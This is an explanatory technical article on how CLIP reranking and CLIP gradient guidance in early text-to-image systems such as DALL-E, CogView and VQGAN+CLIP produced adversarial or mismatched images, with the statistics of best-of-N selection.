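# Adversarial images from CLIP guidance and CLIP reranking in early text-to-image systems

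## What CLIP measures and how a generator can use it

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. In 2021 and 2022, many of these systems relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. Some systems made many pictures and kept the ones that CLIP scored highest. Others used CLIP to alter a picture while they were still making it. Both methods could bring pictures closer to their prompts, but they could also yield adversarial images, which a model scores high for a text even though a person would not say they show what the text describes. Such an image can be a texture with no object in it, or a picture with the words of the prompt painted into it, which is known as a typographic attack.

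The systems used different kinds of generator, and *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) gives a technical history of them. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. It trains against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. The "adversarial" in the name refers to that contest, not to adversarial images. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps.

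### How CLIP learns to match images and texts

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover as many subjects as possible, they drew up 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. OpenAI released the trained model but not the data, so most groups that rebuild CLIP use the open LAION collections, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. These collections depend on the original CLIP. *LAION-400M* (2021) used it to discard every candidate pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. A newer CLIP trained on LAION has therefore learned from pairs selected with the original, so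 it is not a fully independent check on the original's scores.

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. In the version called ViT-B/32, which many later projects used, the image encoder takes in 224 × 224 pixels and each embedding has 512 numbers. Write f(I) for the embedding of image I and g(T) for that of text T. The CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

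cos(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training pushes this number up for true pairs and down for false ones. Radford and colleagues fed the networks N pairs at a time and computed the cosine of every image with every text, which gives a table of N × N values. N of these belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N to mismatches. For image i the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

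−log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

where s is a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of all N. A matching term does the same for each text over all the images, and the training averages the two. Researchers call this a contrastive objective. N was 32,768, so each table had more than a billion entries, and the right caption had to beat 32,767 others.

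Two properties of this loss matter in every later case. First, the loss depends only on differences between cosines. Adding the same amount to every entry in the table leaves it unchanged, so a cosine of 0.3 has no fixed meaning by itself. Second, small differences can have large effects. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100, and at that value a lead of 0.01 in cosine multiplies the odds in favour of a caption by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 by about 148.

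The other property is that anything in an image that helps distinguish its caption from the other captions lowers the loss. This can be the object's shape, a typical background, a colour, a texture or a printed word. In photographs from the web these features tend to occur together, and the score works well. The training set contained no images made to score high with CLIP, so nothing in training pushed the model to score such images low.

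### One number on several scales

In practice, the cosine similarities between CLIP's embeddings of real images and texts fall in a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports values from roughly zero to 0.4, with none negative. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company that helped build a public drawing game around CLIP, gives the usual range as about 0.15 to 0.40.

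Numbers squeezed together like this are awkward to read, and people have stretched them in different ways. Hessel and colleagues defined

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

which spreads the values over roughly 0 to 1, though a very good match can exceed 1. They fitted the factor 2.5 to ViT-B/32 and warned that larger versions of CLIP might need another. Other works have kept the name and changed the formula. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) credits CLIPScore to Hessel and colleagues but multiplies by 100, and so does Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation of a software library for computing metrics. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) also multiplies by 100, "for readability". *RePrompt* (2023) uses "CLIP Score" for the plain cosine. A further variant, which the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) takes from OpenAI's GLIDE system, multiplies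 by the learned scale s, and with s at its cap of 100 that again gives a hundred times the cosine. The webcam version of Roboflow's game maps 0.15 to 0 and 0.40 to 100.

| Form of the score | Value for a cosine of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| Cosine (CLIP similarity) | 0.30 |
| CLIPScore, 2.5 × max(cosine, 0) | 0.75 |
| 100 × max(cosine, 0) | 30 |
| Range 0.15–0.40 stretched to 0–100 | 60 |

The choice of multiplier doesn't affect the ranking within one comparison, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order, but it causes confusion across papers. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) found that some works reported scores near 0.75 and others near 0.3, and explained the gap by the factor of 2.5. Scores are comparable only if they also come from the same version of CLIP, and papers that use different scales have often used different versions.

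Hessel and colleagues proposed CLIPScore to judge captions, not generated pictures. Given an image and a sentence about it written by a person or a program, the score replaces a comparison with captions that people wrote earlier. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, against 44.9 for SPICE, an older metric that needs human reference captions. The team also collected 250 private photographs that had never been posted online, with two machine-written captions for each, and CLIPScore agreed with the majority of human judges in 86 percent of cases. It did poorly on news photographs, where a good caption often says things that can't be confirmed from the picture. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*,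 describe CLIPScore as widely adopted for judging captions.

This record is weaker evidence than it may seem for CLIP's reliability in judging images against a fixed caption. The test images were photographs, screenshots, cartoons and similar pictures that nobody had adjusted to raise a CLIP score. Some captions contained deliberate errors, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle", but the people who planted them were not searching for the wrong caption that CLIP would score highest. Such a search might well have found wrong captions with high scores. In a small text-only example from *RePrompt*, the junk string "#%@)%I" scores higher against "dog" than the word "animal" does.

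### Adversarial examples and the arithmetic of small changes

Neural networks had this weakness before CLIP. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a test image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Images altered to fool one network also tended to be harder than usual for other networks, including some trained on a different set of examples. Adversarial examples are a special case of the adversarial images defined above because they start from an ordinary picture and stay close to it, whereas a picture made from scratch can also fool a model.

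Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of a score with respect to an image is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry tells how fast the score changes as that value rises. The method looks only at the signs. It raises every value with a positive entry by a small amount ε and lowers every value with a negative entry by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to increase a classifier's error. To increase the CLIP similarity s(x, T) between an image x and a text T, the step is

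x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, T))

If the score behaves roughly like a straight line over so short a distance, it rises by about

ε × Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

and no other change of at most ε per value does better. The sum explains the whole effect. No single term is large, but there are a great many terms and they all have the same sign.

A CLIP input image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Let each value run from 0 to 1, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store and one too small to see. If every value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 590 (ε times the number of values) times the average size of a gradient entry. An average of 0.00017, which is an illustration and not a measurement, would raise the cosine by 0.1, or 40 percent of the distance from 0.15 to 0.40. Random noise of the same strength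 has very little effect because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the net effect of noise grows with the square root of the number of values, here about 388, so the aligned change is about 388 times as effective.

The straight line is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the direction that the fast gradient sign method picks and found more bends there than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for why the method works. The method was nevertheless effective in their tests, where one network misread 89.4 percent of altered images of handwritten digits at a larger ε of 0.25. To allow for the bends, an attacker can take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A CLIP-guided generator does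 the same, but it doesn't have to keep its changes invisible and can repaint the entire picture.

People had already tried to make pictures this way with image classifiers. In *Inceptionism*, the work behind Google's DeepDream program, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and changed it step by step towards what a network classed as a banana. They reported that this did not work well until they also required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as similarity between neighbouring pixels. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", patterns that no person could recognize but that a network assigned to a familiar class with 99.99 percent confidence. Their leading explanation was that a classifier only divides up the space of possible images, so the region it gives to a class can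 be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The same reasoning applies to CLIP, because its contrastive training also teaches it to tell things apart.

### Ranking finished images and following the gradient

A generator can use the CLIP score in two ways. In the first, CLIP reranking, the generator makes N images for a prompt, CLIP scores them, and the system keeps the one or few with the highest scores. The generator does not change. The chance that a particular image appears among N draws is at most N times its chance in one draw, so reranking 100 images can make an image at most 100 times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the generator almost never produces meaningless texture, reranking will almost never select it.

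Reranking can still select an image that scores very high for a bad reason, even if the generator rarely produces one. If one output in a thousand is like this, a batch of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and the ranking then puts it first. The risk grows with the number of images in the batch, and it is highest for a generator whose ordinary output includes many odd pictures.

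CLIP guidance uses the gradient. The system makes a first image, shrinks or crops it to CLIP's input size and computes its similarity with the prompt. It then works backwards through CLIP to the pixels, and often through the generator to its starting numbers, to find which changes would raise the score. It makes a small change and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times. This requires access to CLIP's weights, not just its scores. Radford and colleagues had published the weights of their models, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could do it.

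Guidance has no limit like the factor N. If the search changes pixels directly, it can reach any image. If it changes only the generator's inputs, the generator still shapes the result, but the search can push those inputs to values that never occurred in training, where the output may not resemble anything the generator would normally make. How far the result strays also depends on any other constraints on the search.

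A search can leave the set of normal images without using the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm that used only the network's scores. Over thousands of generations, it kept the highest-scoring images, altered them at random and scored the results. Each generation built on the one before, so many weak selections added up, whereas reranking selects only once.

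An earlier measure of image quality had already shown the difference between selecting and optimizing. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Inception Score, which runs generated images through a classifier called Inception. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of Inception's internal features on generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

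Salimans and colleagues used their Inception Score to select generated images. Online workers who had to tell generated images from real ones were right 78.7 percent of the time, but only 71.4 percent of the time when shown just the top 1 percent of images by Inception Score, so selection had made the images more convincing. The researchers cautioned, however, that the score is a rough guide for models trained by an independent criterion, and that "directly optimizing Inception score will lead to the generation of adversarial examples". They did not test this and instead cited the 2013 work on adversarial examples, but the same problem later occurred with CLIP.

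Neither the Inception Score nor FID takes the prompt into account, so a flawless photograph of a cat doesn't lower either score when the prompt was for a bus. To measure whether images fit their prompts, researchers used CLIP similarity and R-precision, which tests whether a retrieval model can pick an image's true caption out of 100. Sometimes the model used for the measurement had also helped to make the images.

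The main systems appeared within little more than a year:

- January 2021: OpenAI presents CLIP together with DALL-E, an autoregressive generator whose pictures it reranks with CLIP.
- March 2021: paint.wtf, the drawing game from Roboflow and its partner Booste, ranks drawings by the public with CLIP.
- Spring 2021: programs that steer the image generator VQGAN by CLIP's gradient begin to circulate among artists; a paper on VQGAN+CLIP follows in April 2022.
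- June 2021: CLIPDraw adjusts the strokes of a drawing by CLIP's gradient.
- December 2021: FuseDream steers a GAN with CLIP.
- December 2021: OpenAI's GLIDE, a diffusion model, puts CLIP guidance to a test with human judges.

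## DALL-E: choosing the best of 512 images with CLIP

The first DALL-E used CLIP only to rerank images it had already generated, so its results show the benefits and drawbacks of selection alone.

### From a caption to 512 candidates

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) built the generator in two stages. The first stage compresses pictures. An encoder turns a 256 × 256 pixel picture into a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes, and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture. This shortens the sequence by a factor of 192, from 196,608 colour values to 1,024 tokens.

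The second stage is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It has 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its input is one sequence of up to 256 text tokens for the caption, followed by the 1,024 image tokens. It learned from 250 million image-text pairs to predict each token from the ones before it. To make a picture, the system gives the transformer a caption, and the transformer computes a probability for every possible first image token. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats this for the next token until the grid is full. The decoder then turns the grid into pixels.

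Because the draws are random, the same caption gives a different picture each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the system uses the transformer's probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it favours the likelier tokens more strongly.

The compression loses fine detail. When Ramesh and colleagues encoded and decoded real pictures, the process sometimes blurred or distorted the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a storefront and the thin lines of an illustration. Every picture DALL-E makes goes through the same decoder.

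Reranking with CLIP is the last step in DALL-E's image generation. Ramesh and colleagues had CLIP choose from 512 candidates unless they stated otherwise, and they kept only the top image when comparing DALL-E with earlier systems. OpenAI's public announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), showed the top 32 of 512 images for each caption in its interactive displays, with no further selection by hand. It noted that reranking "can have a dramatic impact on sample quality".

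### What the original tests measured

Ramesh and colleagues tested DALL-E on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They varied the number of candidates and computed FID and the Inception Score for the images CLIP selected. Both measures improved clearly up to 32 candidates, with diminishing returns after that. Both rely on the Inception network, which had no part in the selection, so the gain was not just a product of CLIP's own scoring. But neither measures how well an image matches its caption, which CLIP was used to assess.

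The team also asked people to compare images from DALL-E and DF-GAN, a GAN trained on MS-COCO that had the best published FID and Inception Score among the earlier systems the team considered. For each of 1,000 captions, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one image from each system and chose which was more realistic and which matched the caption better. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic in 90.0 percent of cases and a better match in 93.3 percent, although DALL-E had never been trained on MS-COCO's captions.

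DALL-E's image in each pair was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512. The percentages therefore measure the generator and the selection together. We can't infer from them how DALL-E would have done with the first image it produced, and Ramesh and colleagues reported no human comparison without reranking.

### The same comparison with and without reranking

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), a later OpenAI project, compared its diffusion model with DALL-E, once with CLIP reranking for DALL-E and once without. GLIDE's own images were not reranked in either case, so GLIDE can serve as a fixed baseline. If reranking helps DALL-E, GLIDE should win less often against the reranked images.

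People saw two images and chose the more photorealistic one, or the one that better matched the caption. Each percentage comes from 1,000 comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. In a third set of comparisons, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through DALL-E's encoder and decoder to give them the same blur as DALL-E's images.

| Condition | DALL-E's temperature | GLIDE wins on realism | GLIDE wins on caption match |
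|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E without reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| DALL-E without reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| DALL-E with reranking | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| DALL-E with reranking | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E with reranking, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| DALL-E with reranking, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

On caption match, reranking lowered GLIDE's win rate by 12 points at temperature 1.0 and by 11 points at 0.85. This roughly halved GLIDE's odds of winning, from about 4.9 wins per loss to about 2.4 at temperature 1.0, and from 4 to about 2.2 at 0.85. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such win rates is about 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drops.

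The realism results show no such pattern. GLIDE's win rate fell by 2 points at one temperature and rose by 3 at the other, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. People therefore saw DALL-E's pictures improve in how well they fitted their captions, but not consistently in how realistic they looked.

In the blurred comparison, where GLIDE's images had the same blur as DALL-E's, its win rate on realism dropped by 17 points at one temperature and 21 at the other. This suggests that much of DALL-E's disadvantage in realism came from its decoder. All the candidates for a caption go through that decoder, so reranking can't find a sharp image among them.

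This can be consistent with the improvement in FID and Inception Score. FID also depends on which objects and scenes appear across a set of images, and the Inception Score on how clearly each image belongs to one class. Selection may improve both scores without making individual images look more like photographs.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It is indirect, because nobody in this experiment compared reranked and unranked DALL-E images for the same caption. Nichol and colleagues also did not state how many candidates CLIP chose from in these comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, they used the best of 256 for one set of sample images and the top 16 of 512 for another.

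### How strongly the best of 512 selects

A simple model gives a sense of how much pressure reranking puts on the CLIP score. Suppose that the scores of a generator's images for one caption follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected score of the best of N images, in standard deviations above the average, is then

N ∫ x Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of images that score below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, shows how to evaluate this integral by computer. For a pocket calculator, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the close approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. The percentile in the last column below is N/(N + 1), which holds for any continuous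 distribution.

| Candidates | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the average | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 94.1 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 97.0 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 98.4 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 99.8 |

The first 32 candidates deliver about two thirds of the total gain. Going from 32 to 512 means making 16 times as many images for one more standard deviation. Ramesh and colleagues found that FID and Inception Score flatten after 32 candidates. Given these numbers, we would expect that even from a perfect judge, so the flattening by itself isn't evidence that CLIP had started to choose bad images.

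### Why the winner's score is too high

CLIP is not a flawless judge, and selection exploits its errors along with its good judgments. Write an image's score as S = M + E, where M is the part that reflects how well the image fits the caption and E is everything else that CLIP responds to. An image can win by having a high M, a high E or some of each. If M and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ²(M) and σ²(E), then an image whose score lies a distance d above the average has a true match that lies, on average, only

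d × σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(E))

above the average.

In an invented example, the candidates for a caption have an average cosine of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and M and E vary equally. The best of 512 will then score about 0.34. Half of its 0.06 lead is a better match and half is error in its favour, so the image is better than average by only half as much as the difference in scores. Scoring it again with the same CLIP model won't correct this, because the same image and caption always give the same cosine. Correcting it requires a held-out evaluator, meaning a scoring model or a group of people that played no part in choosing the image.

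Averaging over a whole batch avoids this problem. Wu and Smith (2023), in *Composition and Deformance*, used an open-source model to generate up to 16 images for a single word and averaged their CLIP scores to estimate how easily the word calls up a mental picture. This estimate had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. If they had used only the top image's score for each word, the result would have depended on the size of the batch as well as on the word.

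An experiment with a much newer generator shows how far the score can diverge from an outside judgment. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a test set for text-to-image systems. They had enough compute for 96 candidates per prompt and selected the best by either CLIPScore or ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings and rankings of generated images. A language model that takes images as input then graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt.

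| Selection | CLIPScore | Grade from the language model | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 84.29 | 5.79 |
| Best by CLIPScore | 0.82 | 86.15 | 5.68 |
| Best by ImageReward | 0.74 | 87.09 | 5.81 |

Selecting by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore by 0.11, nearly four times as much as selecting by ImageReward did, but it raised the outside grade less. It also slightly lowered the aesthetic score, which comes from a network trained to predict how people rate a picture's looks. Comparing the two methods by CLIPScore alone would therefore have favored the one with the lower outside grade. Ma and colleagues call this kind of overfitting to a judge's biases "verifier hacking". The outside grader is itself a model and rated more than fidelity to the prompt, so its grades are weaker evidence than the human votes on DALL-E.

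### Why the winner is rarely a meaningless texture

In the normal model, selection always improves the true match on average, however large the errors are. This depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* treats a related problem, in which a system optimizes a flawed score but is penalized for straying from its original behaviour. The paper proves that if the errors are independent of true value and extreme ones are rare enough, optimization still raises the true value. If extreme errors are more common, the score can climb very high while the true value stays at its starting level.

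A meaningless texture with an enormous CLIP similarity would be an extreme error of this kind. If one in every thousand DALL-E images were such a texture, a batch of 512 would have a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. If the rate were one in a million, the chance would be about 0.05 percent.

DALL-E is probably nearer the second figure. Its transformer learned to continue sequences of tokens from real pictures, and it generates all its candidates before CLIP scores any of them, so nothing steers them towards images that CLIP scores too highly. The decoder also blurs fur and thin lines, which makes it poorly suited to producing finely tuned pixel patterns.

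The amount of selection is small, too. A common way to measure it is the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the generator's original one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies it to exactly this procedure of taking the best of N. For continuous scores it equals

log₂ N − (N − 1) / (N ln 2) bits

or about 3.6 bits for 32 candidates and 7.6 bits for 512. Choosing the best of 512 therefore carries about as much information as seven or eight yes-or-no decisions. One step of the fast gradient sign method makes an up-or-down decision for each of the 150,528 values in CLIP's input. Even a very long run of random candidates has almost no chance of hitting on that combination.

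The human votes are consistent with this. If CLIP had often ranked textures first, DALL-E's images should have done worse against GLIDE on caption match after reranking, but they did better. Ma and colleagues saw a similar result with FLUX. Selecting by CLIPScore did not collapse the quality of individual images, and they note that the selected images still come from what the generator had learned to produce.

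### Ordinary pictures of the wrong scene

Selection can still favour ordinary pictures that CLIP overrates. For example, a candidate with the caption's words written in it might rank higher than it should. A more common problem is that CLIP is poor at checking which colour belongs to which object, where the objects are and how many there are.

DALL-E had trouble with the same things. OpenAI gave the example of a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants, which requires matching four colours to four garments. When captions included more objects, DALL-E tended to mix up such pairings and its success rate fell sharply. A good reranker could make up for this by finding the few correct images in a large batch.

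Deiseroth, Schramowski and colleagues (2022), in *LogicRank*, tested whether CLIP could do so. They used DALL-E mini, outside developers' open-source alternative to DALL-E, to make 200 images for the prompt "one red cube and one blue sphere right of it". Of the five images CLIP ranked highest, the first and second had the colours on the wrong shapes. For other prompts, CLIP's top five included a picture with the objects in the wrong positions and one with the wrong number of objects.

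DALL-E mini made the picture with the wrong number of objects for the prompt "two blue spheres and one red cube", and CLIP ranked it first for that prompt. When Deiseroth and colleagues scored the same picture against the cube-and-sphere prompt above, it got 39.02, on a scale where the cosine is multiplied by 100. That was higher than any image made for that prompt. It also came first when the colours in the prompt were swapped, with 38.41, and for a more complicated description of spheres and a cube. A cosine of 0.39 is close to the top of CLIP's usual range. The picture evidently contained something that CLIP scores highly for coloured spheres and cubes, whatever their arrangement.

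These images are also adversarial, although nobody had searched for a weakness in CLIP and the pictures looked normal apart from showing the wrong scene.

The weakness probably comes from CLIP's contrastive training. Few of the wrong captions in a batch would have had the same words with the colours swapped, so CLIP could nearly always have matched a picture to its caption by detecting red, blue, a cube and a sphere, without detecting which object was which colour.

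Deiseroth and colleagues suggested two explanations. Generated images may contain artifacts that confuse a model trained on real ones, and CLIP and the generator may share blind spots because they learned from similar data. Artifacts can't be the whole explanation, because a further test showed that CLIP also had trouble counting in real photographs. The team sorted MS-COCO photographs by the number of dogs in them and scored each group against a text that named one of the numbers, using the best of several wordings. The right group tended to score higher, but the scores of neighbouring groups overlapped heavily.

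For comparison, they built LogicRank, which checks an image against each condition in the prompt. An object detector finds the shapes in the image and estimates the probability of each shape, colour and position. A reasoning program then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the prompt requires. In an image for "a blue sphere on top of a red cube", the detector gave 1 for the sphere, 0.95 for blue, 0.58 for the cube, 0.83 for red and 1 for the position. The product is 0.46, and its fifth root is 0.86. The user can also see from the low value for the cube which condition is in doubt. For all four prompts that the team showed, LogicRank's top five images matched the description.

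So the batches did contain correct images, but CLIP had failed to rank them first. Suppose one image in 20 is correct. A batch of 200 then holds about ten correct images, but a reranker that can't distinguish them from the rest will put one of them first only 5 percent of the time, however large the batch is.

This was a small demonstration, not a fair general comparison. It covered four prompts about cubes and spheres, people had to translate each prompt into a logical rule, and the team had trained the detector further on 1,000 synthetic scenes of this type. CLIP can still help somewhat with such details. Ma and colleagues also used T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images get colours, positions and numbers right, with separate models as judges. Selecting FLUX's images by CLIPScore raised the result for colour from 0.77 to 0.80, for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.30 and for number from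 0.62 to 0.65. ImageReward did better on all three, at 0.83, 0.32 and 0.68. *EPIC* (2026) reports that CLIP-like scores remain common for choosing among candidates, but objects that a single overall score gives little information about which part of a prompt an image has missed.

### Reranking with other judges

Other teams kept DALL-E's procedure but replaced CLIP. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's Parti, an autoregressive generator with up to 20 billion parameters. Parti made 16 images per prompt and ranked them with CoCa, which, like CLIP, compares image and text embeddings. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 images lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.04 for DALL-E's best of 512. Parti could use the smaller batch partly because it also used classifier-free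 guidance, which steers a generator by the difference between its own predictions with and without the caption. Yu and colleagues found that guidance and reranking complement each other. CoCa was trained on the same data as Parti, including LAION-400M, which had been filtered with the original CLIP. Its scores were therefore not fully independent of either the generator or CLIP.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, did without a separate judge. CogView is a transformer with 4 billion parameters that works much like DALL-E and takes captions in Chinese. After its main training, the team trained it further to do the reverse task and predict a caption from an image. For an image x and a caption t of |t| tokens, the caption loss is

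CapLoss(x, t) = −(1/|t|) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁)

CogView generated 60 images per caption and kept the one with the lowest caption loss. This loss is low when the model, given the image, assigns a high probability to each successive token of the caption. Using 512 candidates per caption, as DALL-E did, would have required generating about 15 billion tokens for the 30,000 captions of the standard test.

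Ding and colleagues also tried using CLIP to select among CogView's images. Selecting by caption loss gave a better FID than selecting by CLIP, but a lower Inception Score. They gave the Inception Score little weight because DM-GAN, an older system, scored highest on it but came last in their human evaluation.

They then proposed caption loss as a metric for comparing systems and reported 2.43 for CogView against 2.87 for DM-GAN, the best of three older GANs. Each CogView image had been selected from 60 candidates because it had the lowest caption loss, so CogView's figure is too low for the same reason that the CLIP similarity of DALL-E's selected images is too high. The ranking was probably still right, because in 2,950 comparisons people chose CogView's image as the best 37 percent of the time and an image from any of the three GANs less than 4 percent of the time. They chose a real photograph,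 blurred by CogView's encoder and decoder, almost 60 percent of the time.

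## VQGAN+CLIP: following the gradient and getting unwanted textures

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not DALL-E's. Programmers and artists outside the company could now score any picture against any text, but they turned to models that other groups had already published to generate the pictures. These models didn't take text as input, so people used CLIP's gradient to steer their output towards a prompt.

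### From Big Sleep to a public notebook

Charlie Snell, a computer science student at Berkeley, described these experiments in the 2021 ML@Berkeley essay *Alien Dreams*. According to Snell, people found within a day of CLIP's release that it could guide a generator. A couple of weeks later, Ryan Murdock, an artist and engineer who posts as advadnoun, published Big Sleep, the first popular program to use CLIP this way. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists a packaged version dated 18 January 2021.

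Big Sleep generated images with BigGAN by adjusting its two inputs, a list of random numbers and a set of weights for 1,000 object categories. Weights & Biases' *Image Generation Based on Abstract Concepts Using CLIP + BigGAN* prints the main part of the code. At every step, the program took 128 random crops of the image, each 50 to 95 percent of its width, and computed the average cosine similarity between the crops and the prompt. The loss was −100 times that average, plus penalties that kept the random numbers close to the bell curve used in BigGAN's training and held down all the category weights except the largest. Even with these penalties, the search often drifted into noise.

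Weights & Biases also reports a small set of trials. Prompts about colours and most emotions worked well. "One cup" produced something like a glass of beer, while the prompts for more cups produced several cup-like objects in no particular number. Prompts about positions produced the right animals, but mostly not in the right places. CLIP has the same weaknesses when used as a reranker, so following its gradient did not avoid them.

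Big Sleep's successor used VQGAN, a generator that researchers at Heidelberg University had presented in December 2020. Murdock connected it to CLIP on 4 March 2021, according to Vice's *AI-Generated Art Scene Explodes as Hackers Create Groundbreaking New Tools*. In April, Katherine Crowson, a programmer who posts as RiversHaveWings, published a version as a notebook, a web page of code that anyone can run on Google's computers. A paper followed a year later.

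Accounts differ on who had the idea of combining VQGAN with CLIP. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a biography for an artists' residency, credits Murdock. *VQGAN-CLIP*, by Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), credits Crowson. The paper says Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time without releasing it, and declined an invitation to become a co-author. PyTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, the documentation of a later tool, describes Crowson's notebook as "inspired by" Murdock's work.

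The notebook spread quickly because it needed no training and could run on a free graphics card. Other people copied and altered it, and companies built services on it. When Crowson and colleagues wrote their paper, they counted more than a dozen commercial apps. Users of six websites, including NightCafe and Wombo Art, had run the method more than 10 million times.

### One step of the search

VQGAN stores a picture much as DALL-E's first stage does, as a grid of codes from a fixed codebook. Schoelzel's *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis* describes these codes as learned visual parts. A decoder turns the grid into pixels. In the full VQGAN system, a transformer fills the grid, having learned which codes occur together in real pictures. VQGAN+CLIP omits the transformer and uses CLIP's gradient to determine the codes.

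A run goes as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. The program takes an image of random pixel values and encodes it as a grid of vectors, called the latent.
3. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, and the decoder turns the result into an image.
4. It cuts many random crops from the image, applies further random changes to them and resizes them to CLIP's input size.
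5. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding for each crop, and the program measures its distance from the prompt's embedding.
6. The program averages the distances. It then works backwards through CLIP, the crops and the decoder to find how each number in the latent affects the average, and shifts all the numbers a little to reduce it.

Steps 3 to 6 then repeat. Crowson and colleagues ran them 400 times for each picture in the paper. They used a learning rate of 0.15 with Adam, a standard optimizer that scales the step for each number according to its recent gradients.

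In step 3, a tiny change to a vector usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the true gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. When computing gradients, the program therefore ignores the replacement, as if the decoder had received the original vectors.

The distance in step 5 is the squared spherical distance. If θ is the angle between the embeddings of a crop and the prompt, in radians, widely used versions of the notebook compute θ²/2. For n crops the CLIP loss is then

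L_CLIP = (1/n) Σₖ θₖ²/2, where θₖ = arccos(cos(cropₖ, T))

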